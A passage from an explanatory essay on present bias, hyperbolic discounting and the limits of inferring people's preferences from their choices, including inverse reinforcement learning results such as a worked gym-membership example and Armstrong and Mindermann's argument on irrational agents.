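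If this explanation is right, reversing the question should reverse the pattern. Suppose the experimenter asks how long a wait for $30 would be as good as $29 today. The right answer is a short delay, but the middle of the list is a long one, so an unsure person who answers near the middle seems too patient. With $6 today, the right answer is a very long delay, so the same person seems too impatient. Shubatt and Yang randomly assigned about 300 people to one version of the question or the other, and the pattern reversed as they had predicted. A real taste for immediate money wouldn't depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

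This result is a reason to distrust discount curves that come from price lists, as is Enke and colleagues' finding that complicated payoffs produce nearly the same curve without any delay. It doesn't explain why people abandon a salad for cake, because that is a direct choice. Shubatt and Yang also don't claim to account for all hyperbolic discounting. The direct choices in their data fit a hyperbola too, though a flatter one than the price lists produce.

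### Evidence of bias that noise doesn't explain

There is no obvious reason for taste shocks to favour immediate gratification. Yet Strack and Taubinsky point out that in most published experiments, people who change their plans tend to switch to the more immediately gratifying option, and they doubt that this is due to coincidence or selective publication. Their theorem shows that any one of these experiments could have a time-consistent explanation. But each explanation needs its own arrangement of shocks, and so many arrangements are unlikely to favour immediate gratification by chance.

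People who switch once are also more likely to switch again. In a study of food deliveries, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger measured the same people's tendency to switch to unhealthier food on two occasions, and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky square these figures and conclude that stable differences between people explain only 4% to 11% of the variation. That seems too low. If each measurement is a stable tendency plus independent noise, the correlation itself is the share of the variation that the stable tendency explains, so 20% to 33% would be a better estimate. Changing circumstances would still account for most of the switching.

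The strongest evidence for present bias comes from experiments on effort. Augenblick and Rabin used a method that meets Strack and Taubinsky's conditions for measuring the bias, and their participants agreed to do less work when they had to start immediately than when the work was for a later date. In a meta-analysis, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) estimated an average present-bias factor between 0.90 and 0.99 in effort experiments, after correcting for selective publication, and found no bias for money.

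These averages may understate the bias because participants in economics experiments usually make many choices, and the experimenter then picks one at random to carry out. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, tested whether this matters. His participants divided 360 tedious tasks (counting the zeros in a string of digits) between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, just before the work began. In the usual design, each choice had a 10% chance of being carried out, and the estimated present-bias factor was 1.009, or no bias. In another group, people knew on the first Wednesday that their choice would be carried out, and the estimated factor was 0.581.

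Strack and Taubinsky's objection applies to both estimates, because unexpected tiredness could have distorted either one. It applies much less to the difference between them, because Reddinger assigned people to the groups at random, so both should have had the same mix of good and bad days. The result also suggests that people feel less temptation when a choice probably won't count, so a real bias can disappear from the data. But people in the second group were both closer to the work and more certain of it than they had been on Monday, so some of the effect may come from a preference for certainty.

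### Asking twice and timing the answer

An observer can separate errors from changes of taste by asking the same question twice on the same day. Suppose 68 of the 100 office workers choose salad on Friday. If each worker has a definite taste by then, they will all repeat their answers ten minutes later. If instead all 100 slightly prefer salad and each has a 32% chance of picking cake by mistake each time, about 44 will give two different answers. People may remember what they said the first time, so Shubatt and Yang mixed their repeated questions in with others.

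Asking people the same question repeatedly can also reveal what kind of noise is present. He and colleagues asked 48 students to choose ten times between each pair of three payments: $100, $95 on the same date, and $120 three months later. Suppose someone chooses the $120 over the $100 at least half the time. If softmax errors were the only noise, she would choose the $120 over the $95 at least as often as she chooses the $100 over the $95. In 20 of the 23 cases that could test this, the students chose the $120 over the $95 less often than that. They almost never chose the $95 over the $100, but when they were in an impatient mood they chose the $95 over the later $120.

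Repeating a question on the same day doesn't separate taste shocks from temptation, because someone who craves cake for either reason will ask for it twice. To tell them apart, the observer needs prices, or several weeks of plans and choices from the same person. A taste shock could move her choice in either direction each week, while temptation should keep moving it in the same direction.

Response times provide more information about how strong a preference is. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021), a friend offered a movie or a hike says "movie" at once, but she hesitates before choosing a movie over a museum. Most listeners would conclude that she likes museums more than hikes, although she has never compared them.

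Gates and colleagues explain this with the drift diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total in favour of one crosses a threshold. Evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in utility, so strong preferences lead to quick choices. The model's choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly, and alpha rises with the threshold. A careful person waits for more evidence and makes fewer mistakes. In Gates and colleagues' experiments, people made stronger inferences from a quick choice when they knew the chooser was cautious than when they knew the chooser was careless.

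A fast answer doesn't prove that a choice was correct. In the basic model, if the strength of the preference is fixed, mistakes take as long on average as correct choices. But people take longest to choose when two options are worth about the same to them. In 2008, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues used this to estimate people's discount rates from how long they took to choose between payments.

The same approach could help detect present bias. An observer could offer a person $100 now or various sums tomorrow, and find the sum she takes longest to decide about. If that sum is $115, but only $102 when both payments are a month later, she is probably present-biased. Ordinary softmax noise would make her answers less reliable but wouldn't change which sum takes her longest.

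Shubatt and Yang found that people also take longer over options that are hard to compare, so a slow answer doesn't necessarily mean that the two options are worth about the same. But under their measure, moving both payments back by a month doesn't change how hard they are to compare, so this difficulty can't explain why the sum people take longest to decide on would differ between the two pairs of dates.

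## The unused gym membership: what stays hidden even when the bias is known

Suppose an observer knows a person's exact hyperbolic discount curve, her alpha and everything about her circumstances except her preferences. Skalse and Abate prove in their 2025 paper on non-exponential discounting that even a long record of her choices won't reveal what she wants, and they use a gym as their example.

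Dora can buy a membership or go home. If she buys, she next stands at the gym door, where she can exercise or go home. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit, which arrives one step after the exercise, 30. She multiplies a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic curve with k = 1. Seen from home, buying and then exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than staying at home, worth 0. At the door she has already paid, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

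### Three ways to handle a change of mind

A resolute Dora keeps the weights she used at home, so at the door she still counts the exercise as 8 and the benefit as 10, and she goes in. A naive Dora buys the membership because she expects to exercise, then changes her mind at the door and has wasted her money. A sophisticated Dora knows she would turn back, so she sees the membership as only a cost of 1 and doesn't buy it. With steady discounting, all three would behave the same way.

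Resolute people can act differently in the same situation, depending on when they made their plan. Suppose someone can take 2 now or 3 one step later. If she plans on the spot, she compares discounted values of 2 and 1.5 and takes the 2. If she made her plan two steps earlier, she compared discounted values of 0.67 and 0.75 and planned to wait for the 3. Because she is resolute, she sticks to that plan.

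To add noise, Skalse and Abate put each type's values into the softmax rule. The table gives the results at an alpha of 1.

| Type | Value of buying, at home | Value of exercising, at the door | Buys | Exercises once she has bought | Buys and doesn't exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% | 9% |
| Naive | 1 | −1 | 73% | 27% | 53% |
| Sophisticated | −1 | −1 | 27% | 27% | 20% |

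(Their printed formula for the resolute agent leaves the immediate reward undiscounted, which would make her turn back. The figure of 2 applies the discount, as their definition of a resolute agent requires.)

The noisy sophisticated agent slightly overestimates her own consistency. She values the membership as if she will make no errors when deciding whether to exercise, and so will never go, but she will actually exercise 27% of the time. If she allowed for her errors, as the walkers in the donut example do, buying would be worth −0.46 to her and she would buy 39% of the time.

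### Different wants, identical choices

Let the observer watch the naive Dora make both choices as often as they like. The logarithm of the odds at each point gives the difference in value between her two options, so the observer learns that buying is better than going home by 1 and that exercising is worse than going home by 1. If going home has a reward of zero, this gives two equations:

exercise + benefit/2 = −1

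buying + the larger of 0 and (exercise/2 + benefit/3) = 1

The two equations have three unknowns. Dora's true rewards of −1, −16 and 30 satisfy them, but so do 1, −1 and 0, which describe a woman who likes having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing out of it. A friend who added up the rewards would urge the first woman to exercise, for a total of 13, and would tell the second to keep her membership and stay at home. For every type of Dora, a different set of rewards like this also fits the equations.

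| Type | True rewards (buying, exercise, benefit) | Other rewards with the same choice probabilities | Best plan under the other rewards, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | −1, −16, 30 | −1, 14, −15 | Don't buy |
| Naive | −1, −16, 30 | 1, −1, 0 | Buy, don't exercise |
| Sophisticated | −1, −16, 30 | −1, −1, 0 | Don't buy |

The sophisticated case may be the most troubling, because a woman who stays away from the gym knowing she would back out at the door makes exactly the same choices as a woman who has no use for a gym.

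Skalse and Abate prove that this is general. In nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, whatever the person's true reward is, some other reward produces exactly the same softmax behaviour but has different best policies under steady discounting. The only exception is a steady discount factor equal to the weight she gives the next step, which for Dora is one half. The proof doesn't measure how plausible the other reward is, and few people buy gym memberships for the pleasure of owning one. But an observer who rejects that explanation is relying on the prior, since the choices fit both explanations.

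*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, with ordinary discounting, softmax behaviour determines the reward except for amounts that cancel out. These amounts don't affect which policy is best. The odds then reflect value measured by the same standard that defines the best policy. Dora's odds at the door, however, count the benefit at half its value, and no number of observations of her choices there shows its full value.

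Analysts often remove the remaining uncertainty with a convention called a normalisation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how it picks one reward from all those that fit. A common choice is to set the reward of one option to zero in every situation. After exercising, Dora's only option is to enjoy the benefit, so this convention would set the benefit to zero and select the reward under which she likes membership cards.

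A second gym would be more useful. Suppose its benefit arrives one step later, so that exercising there is worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 at the door. The difference of 5 between the two gyms must equal the benefit times (1/2 − 1/3), so the benefit is 30 and the exercise itself is worth −16. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns behaviour in a single environment. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that rewards learned in sufficiently varied environments carry over to new ones, even if the observer can't identify them completely. The observer would have to watch many of Dora's visits, since at an alpha of 1 she would exercise at the second gym about once in 400 visits. The observer would also need the right discount curve. With k at 0.5, the observer would infer from the same two records that exercise is worth −21.

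### Whose evaluation counts

Even an observer who knew all three rewards would have to decide what is best for Dora. She judges exercising to be a good plan when she is at home and a bad one when she is at the door. Skalse and Abate point out that when a person's preferences change over time, no single ranking of policies is obviously the right one.

The usual answer is to side with the planner. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, describes a dieter who hides Oreos at the back of a cabinet and occasionally gives in. A robot that treated each lapse as a preference might try to help by moving the Oreos to the kitchen table. Milli argues that a machine should sometimes serve what people want on reflection, and people's own behaviour supports this, since many pay to restrict their later choices. Dora's case gives another reason to side with the planner,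 because she would have favoured the full plan at any time before she could buy the membership. One step before, it was worth 1.67 to her.

But the planner isn't impartial. At home, Dora counts the exercise at half its unpleasantness, and then has to do it when she reaches the door. The planner's view also depends on when she plans. If the benefit were 25, the plan would be worth 0.42 one step before the purchase and −0.67 at the moment of buying, so planners at those two times would disagree about whether it was worthwhile. Adding up the rewards without discounting avoids this disagreement, but Dora never evaluates her life that way.

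*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) divides the person into a fast system 1, which favors immediate gratification, and a deliberate system 2, which must use effort to overrule it. Because system 2's goals stay fixed, they provide a definite standard for judging whether an intervention helps the person. That standard is valid only if system 2's goals are the person's true goals, which the paper explicitly assumes.

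The same assumption lies behind the claim that Fred, the smoker, really wants to quit. The claim holds if his steep discounting is a flaw in how he pursues his goals, but if it reflects how little he cares about tomorrow, each cigarette is a reasonable choice. The planner's view seems the better default when the person would agree in advance to be held to it. Dora would agree if she were sophisticated, because a penalty of a little over 1 for turning back at the door would make her go in, and at home she would then value the membership at 1 instead of −1.

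### Any behaviour fits any preference

So far the observer has known what Dora's flaw is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without knowing the flaw. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer has to work out both from the person's complete behaviour.

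Any behaviour is consistent with any reward function, because some planner would ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. Dora's unused membership therefore fits a love of exercise as well as a hatred of it. A machine that acts on its guess about her reward can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst one possible. The second gym doesn't help, since it revealed the benefit only to an observer who already knew how she plans.

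When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Here are four explanations of why a naive Dora buys a membership and then goes home.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always buys and goes home, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
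| Takes whatever pays most immediately | 1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes whatever pays least immediately | −1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else |
| Does what a naive discounter would do if every reward had the opposite sign | Buying 1, exercise 16, benefit −30 |

All four explanations are absurd but simple. Any correct explanation must generate her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The first three consist of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, which puts them close to the minimum. The fourth is the true explanation with two minus signs added, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what Dora wants from its opposite. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation has the shortest code.

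Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. One reason is that an accurate account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full description of the planner would have to include the size of that difference. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would still fail because of the explanation with the minus signs.

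A narrower kind of simplicity has the same problem. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a person's rewards to change over time and looks for the explanation with the fewest changes. That is sensible for someone who really does switch goals. But an unchanging taste for memberships and mild dislike of exercise would explain the naive Dora's choices with no switches, so this rule would wrongly favour that explanation.

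Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that no observation can supply them. They point out that people often agree on who is behaving irrationally. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must already share such assumptions. Few would seriously consider, for example, that Dora is trying to make herself miserable. The practical question is how much an observer has to assume before the inference works.

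### Learning the flaw, or knowing it

Shah and colleagues tried to assume as little as possible about how people plan. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The people were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, each with and without softmax noise. A neural network learned how they planned from 8,000 demonstrations. One version received the true rewards for 7,000 of them. Another received none, but was first trained to imitate optimal planners, on the assumption that people are fairly close to optimal. The score is the share of the available reward that a machine would collect by acting on the inferred reward.

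| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, with true rewards for 7,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal choice | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, with neither | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimal choice | 71.9% |

The 2.6% figure illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. That network had no information that people seek rewards rather than avoid them, and it learned almost nothing useful.

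Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about the learned planners too, because a neural network plans imprecisely. For people who plan optimally, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the better-informed network 86.9%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages across all 12 kinds of people suggest otherwise, since the learned planners beat the exact calculation by about 15 points or more. The exact calculation did well with noiseless hyperbolic discounters, scoring 96.1% for the naive and 96.7% for the sophisticated. A walker who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however odd the route, but Dora usually turns back before she gets the benefit, so her record lacks that clue.

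The 2019 dual-system paper shows what an observer gains by knowing the form of the bias. Its simulated person walks on a grid that contains a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. Overruling system 1 carries a penalty of five times the pleasure given up. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the person chooses the donut for today or tomorrow but the kale for two days ahead.

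Fitting a model of a rational chooser to 50 noisy walks from every starting square implied that the person likes donuts. Models with the correct form of the two systems recovered the fact that only system 1 likes them. Results were mixed when the model was slightly wrong. The theory has two versions, which differ in whether system 1 foresees being overruled. The model with foresight gave the right order of preferences for a person whose system 1 lacks it, but the model without foresight failed for a person whose system 1 has it.

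This success doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the researchers gave the models an easier problem. The models had the true discount factors and only four rewards to find, and the walks started at many distances from the food, which varied the delays as the second gym did. In Skalse and Abate's setting, any step could carry its own reward, and real records are closer to that. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If Dora's gym closes before she finishes work, for example, the observer may conclude that she hates exercise.

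### A limit on planning

Jacob and colleagues replace softmax noise with a limit on how many steps ahead a person can plan, and they infer that limit for each person. Their simplest test used simulated people who could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The model had to infer both the value of each exit and the planning limits. It then predicted 44% of the next moves correctly, compared with 20% for a softmax model, which is no better than guessing among at most four directions.

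The simulated people followed the model's own assumptions, and the model recovered their planning limits almost perfectly. It was still wrong about what they wanted, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to these inferred rewards.

With real people the gains were much smaller. The researchers tested how often each model identified the colour a speaker meant, using 46,994 rounds of a game where the speaker describes one of three colours to a listener. When they grouped players by skill, the planning model was right 84.0% of the time and the softmax version 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the planning model scored 82.7% and the softmax version 83.5%. A model with no planning scored 83.3%.

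In chess, the planning model predicted 44.17% of moves when the researchers grouped players by rating, against 43.77% for a rival model that varied how far players trust their first instincts. The inferred planning limits rose with players' ratings and with the time they had to think, which is evidence that the limits measure something real. But everyone in the chess data wanted to win, so this test couldn't show whether the method recovers an unknown goal.

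The gym problem also arises when people have a planning limit. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers people who give full weight to everything within a certain number of steps and none to anything beyond. If Dora sees only one step ahead, then at home she notices the price and the exercise but not the benefit, so she doesn't buy a membership. If a friend gives her one, she sees the benefit from the door and goes in.

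### Asking before the temptation

Milli changes the kind of evidence rather than the model of the flaw. The analysis uses a theory of temptation by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it. Each option has a commitment utility, which is its value to someone who has no alternative, and a temptation utility. The person picks the option with the highest sum of the two. When choosing among menus, she values each at its highest sum minus the temptation utility of its most tempting option.

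Suppose two women both go home when they reach the gym door. The first has commitment utilities of 2 for exercise and 0 for home, and temptation utilities of 0 and 3. The second has commitment utilities of 0 and 2, and temptation utilities of 2 and 1. Each woman's utilities sum to 2 for exercise and 3 for home, so an observer at the door can't tell them apart. Milli proves that for any record of choices made under temptation, there is a person who would have made the same choices but whose commitment preferences are exactly reversed.

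Their advance evaluations of the menus are different.

| | Exercise only | Free choice | Home only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second woman | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first woman would like someone to make her exercise, while the second would like someone to keep her out of the gym. For any pair of options, comparing each one alone with a free choice between the two shows which one the person would pick and which tempts her more. An observer can then sort all the menus without asking about each one. Ten options make 1,023 possible menus, but these fall into at most 55 groups of equal value. The number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of options, or more slowly if an approximate ranking is enough.

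The method is designed to take the planner's preferences as the true ones, and it assumes that she answers without error and foresees her temptations. If Ana avoided the street with both restaurants only because she might choose wrongly there, the method would wrongly infer that pizza tempts her, but it would still correctly infer that she prefers noodles.

A naive person is harder to help. Dora expects to exercise anyway, so she would say that locking her into it makes no difference, and someone using the method would conclude that going home doesn't tempt her. Her attendance record would contradict that, so an observer who had both her answer and the record could work out that she is naive.
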